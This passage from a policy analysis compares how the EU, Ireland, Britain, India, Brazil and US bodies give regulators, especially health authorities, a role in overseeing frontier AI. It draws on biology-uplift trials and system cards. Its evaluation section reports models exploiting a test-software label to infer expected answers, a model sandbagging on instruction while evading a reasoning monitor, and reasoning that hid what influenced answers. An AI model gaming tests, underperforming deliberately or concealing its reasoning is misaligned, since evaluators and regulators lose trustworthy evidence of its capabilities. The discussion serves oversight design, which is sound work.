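For the developer's own chatbot, the Omnibus partly closes the gap between product and model. One office can examine both the chatbot and the model behind it, without having to ask a foreign company's customer what changed. But no health regulator sits on that office, which now oversees a very common health use of AI, ordinary people asking a chatbot what is wrong with them. A health regulator can still intervene if the developer promotes the chatbot for a medical purpose, since that could make it a medical device. Otherwise it has to persuade officials in Brussels to act.

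For medical devices, however, the Omnibus may reduce health regulators' work under the AI Act. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) describes a new power for the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. If the Commission used this power for medical devices, health regulators would do more of their work under device law, which they know well. The Omnibus also delays the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*), with a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Health regulators therefore have a role under the AI Act well before most of the rules they are supposed to enforce take effect.

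### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Ireland has chosen what its government calls a distributed model. Existing regulators enforce the AI Act in their own fields, and a small central office coordinates them. Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight*, a law firm's note, gives one reason for the choice, the hope that businesses will find it easier to comply if they deal with a regulator they already know. Irish Legal News' *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies* reported the list of fifteen authorities, which falls into five rough groups:

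- Health: the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA), which regulates medicines and devices, and the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service.
- Work and commerce: the Health and Safety Authority, the Workplace Relations Commission, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, and the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment.
- Finance and data: the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission.
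- Media, communications and utilities: Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator), the Commission for Communications Regulation and the Commission for Regulation of Utilities.
- Transport: the Commission for Railway Regulation, the National Transport Authority, the Marine Survey Office and the Minister for Transport.

The HPRA was on the original list. Under Ireland's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025*, it is also the notifying authority for medical devices and diagnostic tests, so it oversees the organisations that certify them.

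The HSE, one of five authorities that the government announced later, is a stranger choice because it runs public hospitals. Depending on which systems it supervises, it could both buy an AI tool and police it. Few organisations are better placed to see how a tool fails on a busy ward, but the HSE may be slow to declare a tool unsafe if it has spent heavily on it. The HPRA has no such stake, so it would make sense for the HPRA to handle cases that involve the HSE's own purchases.

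### What the Irish AI Office and its board do

Parliament passed the Irish law quickly. The parliamentary library's *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026) lists the first main debate for 24 June 2026, and the president signed the Act on 21 July. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026) established the AI Office of Ireland ten days later. The office is an independent statutory body, separate from the similarly named AI Office in Brussels, though the two need to work together.

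The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026) makes the Irish office responsible for coordinating the competent authorities so that they apply the EU law consistently. The office must help them share information, support their joint investigations and give them access to technical and legal expertise. It is also Ireland's single point of contact for the EU AI Act and has a duty to promote innovation.

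In Ireland, the strongest powers belong to the authorities that the AI Office coordinates. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) describes how market surveillance authorities can issue notices, prohibit or seize products, and pursue fines or prosecutions, with independent adjudication and court oversight. The HPRA can act against a dangerous device without the office's permission. This is nearly the reverse of the American bodies, whose members gain no new legal power by joining.

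A seven-member board, appointed by the Minister for Enterprise, governs the office. It decides by majority, with a quorum of five and a casting vote for the chair. It votes on matters such as how the office runs, not on whether a hospital may keep using an AI system. A voting seat is therefore not what a regulator would most want, since it would give the HPRA influence only over the coordinator's priorities.

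In any case, the Act reserves no seats for regulators. Members sit as individuals, chosen for relevant experience, and the minister could appoint the first seven without the public selection process that later members must go through. Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) gives their backgrounds:

- Mary Doyle, the chair, is a former senior civil servant whose career included the health department.
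- Deirdre Ahern is a law professor at Trinity College Dublin.
- Michelle Kearney led the work of setting up the office from inside the enterprise department.
- Siobhan Noble is the chief data and AI officer of a financial services company.
- Donal Rooney is an accountant and former finance chief.
- Alessandra Sala leads AI and data science at a digital media company.
- Alan Smeaton is an emeritus professor of computing.

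None of the biographies mentions the HPRA or the HSE. The office's best link to health is its chief executive, Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council, the body that regulates doctors. He also belongs to a World Health Organization working group on the regulation of AI for health. He can attend board meetings and advise the board, but he cannot vote. His knowledge is useful, but the office will lose it when he leaves, and regulating doctors is different work from judging medical devices.

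The co-operation forum is probably the more useful place for the HPRA. The Act requires the office to establish this forum for the authorities that enforce the AI Act, but provides for it in one sentence, with no voting rule, minimum number of meetings or power to overrule a member. Fifteen authorities with very different budgets will have to agree on how to read the same law. If two disagree, the office can encourage consistency, but the Act's list of its functions includes no power to impose it.

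Two other provisions could strengthen the health regulators' role. The board can set up committees that include outsiders, so it could form one on clinical AI with people from the HPRA. The office can also borrow staff from other public bodies if the employer, the employee and the minister agree, though a regulator short of AI specialists may be unwilling to lend one. The detailee rule in the lapsed American bill S. 5616 was similar, except that it would have obliged each agency to lend somebody.

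The minister can direct the office to follow government policy on AI, except in its work of coordinating authorities, helping them share information or giving them access to expertise. This exception partly protects regulators from a department that also wants to attract AI companies, but the minister still appoints the office's board and controls its funding.

The office must keep a register of serious incidents with high-risk AI reported under the EU Act. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 largely leaves injuries from medical devices to the existing reporting system for devices, and requires a separate AI report only when an incident breaches fundamental rights. A device that misses heart attacks would therefore appear in the HPRA's files but might never reach the register. Unless the HPRA passes such cases on through the forum, the register could omit many of the AI incidents that hurt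 patients in Ireland.

It is too early to judge whether the distributed model works, because the office is only a few months old and the government has promised further legislation in autumn 2026 to take account of the Omnibus. There is some evidence of the model's drawbacks across the EU. According to the Omnibus's preamble, late standards and slow progress in setting up national governance have burdened companies more than legislators expected. Countries that chose a central regulator can also be late, but organising fifteen authorities takes more work than organising one.

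### Britain's separate testers and regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, usually with access that developers grant by agreement. An opinion column in Mint called it the world's best-funded agency for this work, with an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company at first restricted because of its cyber abilities.

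AISI cannot order a developer to do anything. According to the column, it should have that authority because a government tester with real powers would provide a clearer route from finding a danger to stopping it. This argument is strong for a model that could help attackers break into power stations, but weaker for one already used in hospitals. AISI's staff are experts in models and would need somebody else to tell them what patients lose when a model is withdrawn. If AISI gained enforcement powers, its links with health regulators would therefore be much more important than they are now.

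Those regulators keep their existing powers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which is part of the health department, regulates medical devices, including software, and has set up a national commission on AI in healthcare. The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and other providers in England. Neither has a formal seat at AISI, which is a team of testers and, unlike TRAINS, has no member agencies. According to the column, AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so a tester who noticed a weakness relevant to clinical products could not simply tell the MHRA.

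Some British regulators do coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. It has four members:

- the Competition and Markets Authority
- the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection
- Ofcom, the communications regulator
- the Financial Conduct Authority.

The forum is voluntary. Its members can compare plans and answer companies' questions together, but each still decides its own cases. They include a financial regulator but no health regulator, because the forum was set up in 2020 to coordinate the regulation of online services, well before hospitals began using large language models. The MHRA can talk to any of the four members separately, but it takes no regular part in their shared work on AI.

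In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. It based its case on the severity of the risks to human rights, whereas AISI's concern is security. Health offers some support for the committee's view. A patient harmed by a wellness chatbot in Britain may have a complaint about a device, personal data, misleading advertising or online safety, and each falls to a different regulator. A single AI regulator would at least have to accept the complaint.

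If a single regulator took over all AI in medical devices from the MHRA, it would have to rebuild clinical expertise the MHRA already has, and a manufacturer whose device combined software with a physical sensor might face two authorities for one product. A regulator that covered frontier models and products that no other regulator covers, and left devices with the MHRA, would avoid most of these problems. But it would need a dependable way of working with the MHRA, which would again raise the question of sectoral membership.

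The British government still follows a 2023 white paper, under which existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields. In 2024 ministers promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but they had produced no bill by September 2026. A health authority that wants to influence frontier models therefore depends on AISI's goodwill, and AISI depends on the developers' goodwill.

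### India and Brazil

India's plan is closest to Britain's in legal force. The guidelines the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025 are not binding and advise against a separate AI law for now. They propose an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and an expert committee to advise it. Sectoral regulators would continue to enforce their own laws, and the AI Safety Institute would contribute testing and research.

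A place in the Governance Group would not add to the legal powers of India's drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, which also handles medical devices. The group could still be valuable if it gave the regulator early notice of test results or stopped two ministries from issuing conflicting rules to the same hospital.

A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would go further, creating a national system for regulating AI, coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD). Sectoral regulators would belong to the system and keep responsibility for AI in their fields, and a permanent council would help them cooperate. Anvisa, which regulates medicines and medical devices, would be the obvious health member.

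The most useful feature of the Brazilian design is that the ANPD would have full powers over AI in activities without a sectoral authority. If Anvisa decided that a wellness chatbot was not a medical device, the ANPD would still regulate it. The American agencies have no equivalent rule. However, the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, so it would need Anvisa's help with a product that gave dangerous advice.

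### Coordination, votes and sight of the model

| Place | Legal status | Coordinator | Health authorities | Who examines frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law, amended in July 2026 | AI Office, with advice from the AI Board | No reserved seat; device regulators can take part in sub-groups | AI Office |
| Ireland | Binding law since July 2026 | AI Office of Ireland | HPRA and HSE are competent authorities | AI Office in Brussels |
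| Britain | No frontier AI law; regulators use existing powers | None for all sectors | MHRA and Care Quality Commission, both outside the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | AISI, by agreement with developers |
| India | Non-binding guidelines | Proposed AI Governance Group | Drug regulator keeps its powers over devices | AI Safety Institute, in an advisory role |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate only | ANPD, if the bill becomes law | Anvisa would be a sectoral authority | Depends on the final law |

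Votes matter less in these systems than the American debate about seats might suggest. The EU Board's members vote mostly on advice, and the Irish board's members vote on running an office. A health regulator can order a device off the market under its own statute, without a majority vote. The choice of coordinator probably has more effect on daily work, because the coordinator writes the agenda and decides who hears about a problem. An enterprise ministry, a science department and a data protection authority will each notice different things.

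None of these arrangements has a health regulator present when a frontier model is tested. The EU comes closest to giving one a right to the results. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office must obtain the information and pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The HPRA could use this if a model update made a hospital's triage assistant dangerous. But it would first have to suspect the assistant and try every other way of getting the information, and 30 days is a long time when an emergency department is using the assistant.

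## Which regulators have a case for a seat

A device regulator that may wait 30 days for information about a model has good reason to want a seat on the body that tests models. So do many other authorities. Banks, airlines, employers and power companies all use AI, and a body with a member for every affected field would struggle to decide anything. Four tests help to sort the claims:

- Knowledge: the authority knows something that the body's own staff do not.
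- Legal power: the authority can do something the body needs done and cannot do itself.
- Evidence: the authority receives reports of harm that others do not see.
- Response: the authority must act when harm occurs, whether or not it had a part in the decision that led to it.

Most authorities with an interest in AI pass at least one test, so passing one can't be enough for a vote. There is usually a simpler alternative. If an authority has useful knowledge, the body can ask for it. Reports of harm can go through a shared reporting system, and an authority that must respond to emergencies mainly needs early warning. A regulator with legal power over a product can use that power without a vote by the body.

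A vote covers everything the body decides, so an aviation regulator invited for its accident reports would also vote on whether a model's biology results are alarming, which is outside its expertise. A vote makes more sense for a regulator that passes several tests and would have to carry out the body's binding decisions. Few existing bodies make binding decisions about models.

### Two reasons to include health authorities

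A model may help somebody make a biological weapon, or it may harm patients in ordinary care. Making a weapon is deliberate misuse, probably by someone outside the health system, and might happen once with terrible results. Mistakes in patient care could happen every day in thousands of places, each of them small by comparison. Both are health problems, but they need different expertise, which in the United States is found in different parts of HHS.

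| Test | Biological weapons | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | NIH and CDC know pathogens and laboratory work | FDA knows clinical products and the evidence they need |
| Legal power | CDC registers and inspects laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens | FDA can act against medical devices; the Medicare agency sets conditions for hospitals |
| Evidence | CDC receives disease reports from states and laboratories | FDA receives reports of deaths and injuries linked to devices |
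| Response | CDC investigates outbreaks; HHS leads the federal medical response | FDA deals with faulty devices; hospitals treat the injured |
| Main gap | No health agency has power over the model itself | Many health chatbots are not devices |

CDC has the best overall case on weapons. It would have to investigate an attack, and it already helps run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. NIH's case rests mainly on its knowledge, which is enough for its place on a testing taskforce like TRAINS but would not be enough for a seat on a body that plans outbreak response. FDA would matter after an attack, because it authorises emergency vaccines and treatments, but its device reviewers have no special skill in judging whether a model could help an attacker.

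The order reverses for patient harm, where FDA passes all four tests for medical devices while CDC and NIH have little to add beyond research. A single "health seat" would therefore leave one of the two dangers without a competent member, unless HHS could send different people for different subjects.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. bill that lapsed, put the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on its coordination list but limited the required red-teaming to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. HHS would have helped design the evaluation that developers had to run before deployment, but the bill named only NIST, CISA and the Department of Energy to help write the red-teaming standards. An HHS official in the proposed office would have had no obvious way to put misdiagnosis on its agenda.

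### A laboratory trial with novices

How much weight the weapons rationale deserves depends on how much models help people who lack training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type not known to cause disease.

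The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked without human guidance and had to find their own protocols and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

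The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is so wide that AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

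The tasks were much harder than the team expected. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At participants' actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, AI access probably helped modestly. It may not have helped at all, and it seems unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

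Smaller results were consistent with this. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Of those with AI, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models did worse at DNA assembly, often giving participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

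The trial could overstate or understate the real risk. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to join the steps into one complete project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board and gave advice on the design, but had no authority over it.

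### Biological findings from 2026 models

For newer models, most public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the company's level for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI calls the rating a precaution and says laboratory studies may change it. The company found that Astra fell short of "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person.

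Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reaches a similar judgement. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as able to replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether the model passes even the lower threshold, helping to make known weapons.

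The models score well above people on written tests. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, human virologists averaged 22.1 percent, while Astra scored about 56 percent and Mythos 5.1 about 58 percent. OpenAI set its threshold for concern on this test at 31 percent, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score, and Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average. Both models scored well above both thresholds, so the difference didn't matter here, but it could with a less capable model.

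SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested an earlier OpenAI model before release. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. After its limited release, with safeguards in place, the model answered 99 percent of safe biology prompts and refused 66 percent of high-risk ones. The best performers on that test refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk prompts. This matters to a health authority because a company's safeguards may fail even when it describes the model's abilities accurately.

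Expert reviews were less striking than the test scores. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found errors of scale and guesses presented as confident figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward.

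That pattern fits the trial. A novice can get a lot of information from a model and still be unable to tell which part is wrong. But this protection depends on models still making mistakes, and developers are working hard to remove those mistakes.

### What an evaluator needs

A member who reads only the final scores would miss scoring choices that can decide the result. In one of OpenAI's tests, on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra answered 63 percent of questions correctly. It also refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. Whether the model crossed the 80 percent threshold depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, left refused questions out of its scores.

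To get round this problem, an evaluator needs a version of the model without its trained refusals. SecureBio had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Without similar access, a health authority would partly be measuring the model's tendency to refuse rather than its capabilities.

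The evaluator must also understand how a test can go wrong. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of its models had used a label in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. This is evidence that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, not that it tends to do so unprompted, but it is still a good reason to distrust a low score that nobody has checked by other means.

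Finally, someone has to test what people can do with the model in a real laboratory, which takes biologists, safe premises, ethical review and plenty of time. NIH and CDC can supply much of this, but neither is likely to know how to remove a model's refusals or detect deliberate underperformance. AI testers have those skills but lack the biological expertise and facilities. This is the best argument for putting health scientists inside a testing team instead of sending them its results.

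Some biological dangers fall outside a health authority's remit. In one Anthropic exercise, teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without it. An agriculture department would judge that work better than the CDC would.

### Evidence of harm to patients

Most of the public evidence on patient harm also comes from tests. The study in which a model often underrated the urgency of medical emergencies is still one of the more worrying results, because a patient given that advice may stay at home. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of tasks that clinicians give to AI, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders award points against a list of criteria, so the score means that Astra often leaves out or gets wrong something on the list, not that a third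 of its answers would hurt somebody.

Almost three weeks after publishing HealthBench figures for Astra, OpenAI corrected them because it had configured the tests wrongly. Such mistakes are ordinary in research, but a regulator that relied on the developer's figures would have started with incorrect results.

OpenAI found a less familiar problem when it tested whether people can follow Astra's reasoning. In one set of health questions, called Patient Opinion, it introduced a controlled change and checked whether the change's influence was visible. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning often gave a justification that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did, but a doctor who checked the reasoning to see why the model had reached a conclusion could still get the wrong explanation.

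Patients are also badly placed to catch errors. When Anthropic's reviewers tested weapons scenarios, they noticed that knowledgeable users corrected the model and others did not. The same is probably true of questions about chest pain, since a cardiologist can reject a bad answer but a patient is asking because they don't know.

None of these tests measures how many patients are injured, and the reports FDA receives can fill only part of that gap. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. Those duties do not cover a chatbot that isn't a device, or an AI administrative assistant that leaves an allergy out of a summary. FDA therefore passes the evidence test for devices but largely fails it for other health uses of frontier models. Giving FDA a seat would not produce the missing reports, because someone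 would first have to create a way for hospitals and patients to submit them.

### The same tests in other sectors

The table applies the tests mainly to American authorities, except in data protection, where Europe has specialised regulators and the United States has no general federal one.

| Authority | Knowledge | Legal power | Evidence | Response | Where the case is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
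| Financial regulators and Treasury | How one failure spreads between firms | Banks and some of their technology suppliers | Cyber incident reports from banks | Keep banks and payments working | Little knowledge of harm outside finance |
| Energy and nuclear authorities | Weapons physics, classified testing, power systems | Nuclear materials and plants; classified nuclear information | Reports from plants and grid operators | Nuclear and power emergencies | Little to add on ordinary consumer uses |
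| Aviation regulators | Proof that critical software is safe | Aircraft, airlines and manufacturers | Detailed accident and near-miss reports | Can ground aircraft | Frontier models probably have little part yet in certified flight systems |
| Consumer protection authorities | Deception and unfair business practices | Most companies, including AI developers | Complaints from the public | Mostly investigate after the event | Little experience of testing dangerous abilities |
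| Data protection authorities | Personal data and privacy | Can restrict how developers use personal data | Breach reports and complaints | Can order a company to stop using data | Many serious model risks involve no personal data |
| Labour authorities | Working conditions and employment | Employers, seldom developers | Injury reports and workers' complaints | Enforce workplace law | Job losses build up slowly and call for policy more than model testing |

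Outside health, the Department of Energy has the best claim to a seat, at least on a body that tests for weapons risks. S. 5616 listed both the department and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile. The department's laboratories already belong to TRAINS. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, has a weaker claim to test models because it does not design weapons.

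Financial regulators have a good case for a different reason. They are used to assessing what happens when many firms depend on one supplier, which is the problem a shared model creates. But their knowledge is limited to the financial system, so they make better permanent members of a body that handles cyber incidents than of one that judges biological tests.

Consumer and data protection authorities have power over developers themselves, which most sectoral regulators lack. An oversight body without binding powers might need them more than it needs aviation or labour regulators, but it would not need their vote on whether a model can design a pathogen. Aviation regulators' case for a seat could quickly become stronger if manufacturers began to put frontier models into flight systems, so the rules should allow membership to change.

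### The case for keeping regulators out

Someone who prefers a small expert body could accept the four tests and still exclude most regulators, because the body could hire its own doctors, biologists and bankers. They would work for it full time and have no other institution to defend. S. 5616 would have required staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and allowed the office to appoint up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. SecureBio is also evidence that an organisation can do serious biological testing without being a health authority.

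This argument is right about the knowledge test and weakens the case for seats based on knowledge alone, but it has much less force against the other three tests. A doctor who leaves FDA to work for a testing office does not bring FDA's legal powers and has no duty to run the response when something goes wrong. The office could arrange to receive the reports FDA collects, but that requires FDA's cooperation. Even S. 5616 combined specialist staff with officials on loan from the listed agencies, and the fields it named for the staff did not include clinical medicine.

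A second objection is that regulators lack people who understand frontier AI. FDA, for example, has little experience with generative AI devices and has also had staff cuts. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at FDA, 2,400 at CDC and 1,200 at NIH, although it promised to spare FDA's product reviewers and inspectors. Agencies short of AI experts may send whoever is free, and such a member could slow the body down without improving its decisions.

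The shortage extends beyond sectoral regulators. When Britain's well-funded AISI examined whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, it could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, and limited time made the other tests less thorough. If even the specialists are this stretched, FDA's shortage of AI staff is more a reason to train people and share testing facilities than to exclude the agency. A fair minimum would be for each member to send at least one person who can question a test result, such as a score that depends on how the tester counted refusals.

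The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that a regulator may apply rules designed for its own products where they don't fit. Drug and device regulation usually starts with a stated use, followed by evidence that the product is safe and effective for it. A frontier model has no single use, and nobody could run a clinical trial for every question people might ask it. If the FDA insisted on its normal standard of proof before release, few general models would reach the public.

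FDA has shown little sign so far of wanting to do this, since its August 2026 discussion paper concentrates on finished devices. But a seat could change its incentives, because once an agency shares responsibility for a model's release, its officials may expect blame for any later injury, and their safest response is to ask for more evidence.

The novice trial shows that health research methods can produce good evidence but are slow. Hong and colleagues used the random assignment, advance registration and blinded assessment common in medical research, and so produced better evidence than a written test could. The laboratory work took eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it ended, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, the models in the trial were no longer the best available. A health authority's experience of designing trials would improve an oversight body. But if the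 authority demanded a completed trial before every release, the results would usually be about models that developers had already replaced.

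## What a seat allows its holder to do

A health authority could insist on a completed trial before every release only if its seat let it block releases. Most seats carry far less power. The table ranks six forms of participation by formal strength, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the member receives | What it can change | How others can ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Papers and discussion at the meetings it attends | What the other members know, if the chair lets it speak | Settle the matter before the meeting |
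| Detailee | Drafts, data and daily contact with the staff | The design of tests and the wording of advice | Overrule the detailee, who now works for the body |
| Consultation | A request for its view before a decision | The arguments the decision-makers hear | Ask late, then decide as planned |
| Right to a written answer | The reasons for rejecting its advice | How much trouble it is to reject the advice | Write a thin explanation |
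| Vote | The papers for each decision and a share in making it | The result, if the count is close | Outvote it |
| Concurrence | The proposal, with a power to refuse it | Whether the decision takes effect | Define the decision so that the rule doesn't apply, or appeal to a higher authority |

An oversight body can easily reduce consultation to a formality. It could send an authority 300 pages on a Friday and decide on the Monday, and this would still count as consultation. A rule that sets a minimum reply time and lists the documents the authority must receive makes this harder.

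The right to a written answer is a stronger power. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a council of US financial regulators that can formally recommend stricter rules to one of its members. That regulator must adopt the rules, or similar ones, or explain to the council in writing within 90 days why it won't. The council has used this procedure only once, for money market funds in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), and the SEC later acted on the recommendation.

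### Votes on the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created that council, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), after the 2008 crisis. Some regulators and other observers thought each agency had watched its own firms and missed the danger to the whole system. A frontier model used in many sectors poses a similar problem.

Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, FSOC has 15 members:

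- Ten can vote: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council, the heads of eight financial regulators, and an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent.
- Five cannot vote: the heads of two Treasury offices and three state officials, one each from insurance, banking and securities regulation.

The chair can exclude the non-voting members from meetings only if the member agencies vote to allow it, and only to protect the exchange of confidential supervisory information. That exception could matter a great deal on an AI body, where the confidential material would include the test results a health member most wants to see.

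FSOC must meet at least once a quarter and makes most decisions by a majority of the voting members then serving. Its main power is to designate a nonbank financial company as a risk to the financial system, which places the company under Federal Reserve supervision. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. The Congressional Research Service calls this an effective veto for the Secretary. For one emergency power, over federal help to firms that deal in derivatives called swaps, the two-thirds must also include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A law could require health concurrence in the same way, by making a named health official's vote necessary for approval.

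Each vote belongs to the head of an agency, even if a bipartisan commission runs that agency. The SEC chair can therefore vote at FSOC without the approval of the other SEC commissioners, some of whom reportedly complained in 2014 that they lacked access to its meetings. Similarly, if the HHS secretary held the vote for a health seat, the secretary could cast it against the advice of FDA's reviewers or CDC's scientists.

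A voting member with the relevant expertise can also be outvoted. In September 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer Prudential by seven votes to two. The Council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013) includes the dissents, one of them from the insurance expert. He objected that the analysis assumed millions of life insurance customers would suddenly withdraw their money, on an unprecedented scale. John Huff, a state insurance commissioner without a vote, complained that the Council had treated insurance like banking.

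Neither dissent changed the result, although the Council lifted the designation in 2018. The experts may have been wrong in 2013, since people who know an industry well can trust it too readily. A health member should expect to be outvoted in the same way by colleagues who know more about cybersecurity than about medicine. The right to publish a dissent is useful in that case because it leaves a record for Congress and any court that reviews the decision.

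### How one recusal decided the AIG vote

On 22 September 2017 FSOC voted six to three in favour of lifting its designation of another insurer, AIG. Jay Clayton, who then chaired the SEC and now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, had recused himself because his former law firm had worked for AIG, as Fox Business reported in *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight*.

The result depended on whether Clayton was "then serving". Counting him, there were ten members, and two-thirds of ten is 6.67, so the motion would have needed seven votes and failed. Without him there were nine, so it needed only six votes and passed.

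Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury Secretary, wanted to leave Clayton out of the count because he was recused. According to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2017), he cited legal advice that counting a recused member would turn the recusal into a "no" vote and encourage companies to provoke recusals. Martin Gruenberg, who headed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, thought the Council should have settled the question before it voted on AIG. After other members asked for more time, Mnuchin put off the decision for a week.

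On 29 September the Financial Stability Oversight Council resolved that a disqualified member does not count as serving. The vote was again six to three, with the same three members against, and Mnuchin then declared AIG's designation rescinded, according to the minutes of that second meeting. Six is a majority whether nine or ten members are counted, so an ordinary majority had decided what the two-thirds rule meant when everybody knew AIG would benefit.

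Recusals would probably be common on an AI oversight body, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The body's charter should state how to count recusals.

### Lead agencies on the Committee on Foreign Investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some property deals, for risks to national security. It has nine full members: the departments of the Treasury (chair), State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, and the White House science office. The Labor Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence are non-voting members, and CFIUS lists five more White House offices as observers.

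Treasury and a co-lead agency run each review. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The lead agencies have 45 days to assess the deal, using a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence.
2. If a serious risk remains, or in certain other cases, the Committee opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. In extraordinary circumstances it can add 15 days, if the head or deputy head of a lead agency asks in writing.
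3. The Committee clears the deal, agrees or imposes conditions, or refers it to the President.
4. The President has 15 days to decide.

The longest route therefore takes 120 days. Under the Committee's regulations, a single full member can force the investigation by advising that the deal threatens national security and that nobody has dealt with the threat. This power is useful to a member in the minority because it gives them more time, though not a veto.

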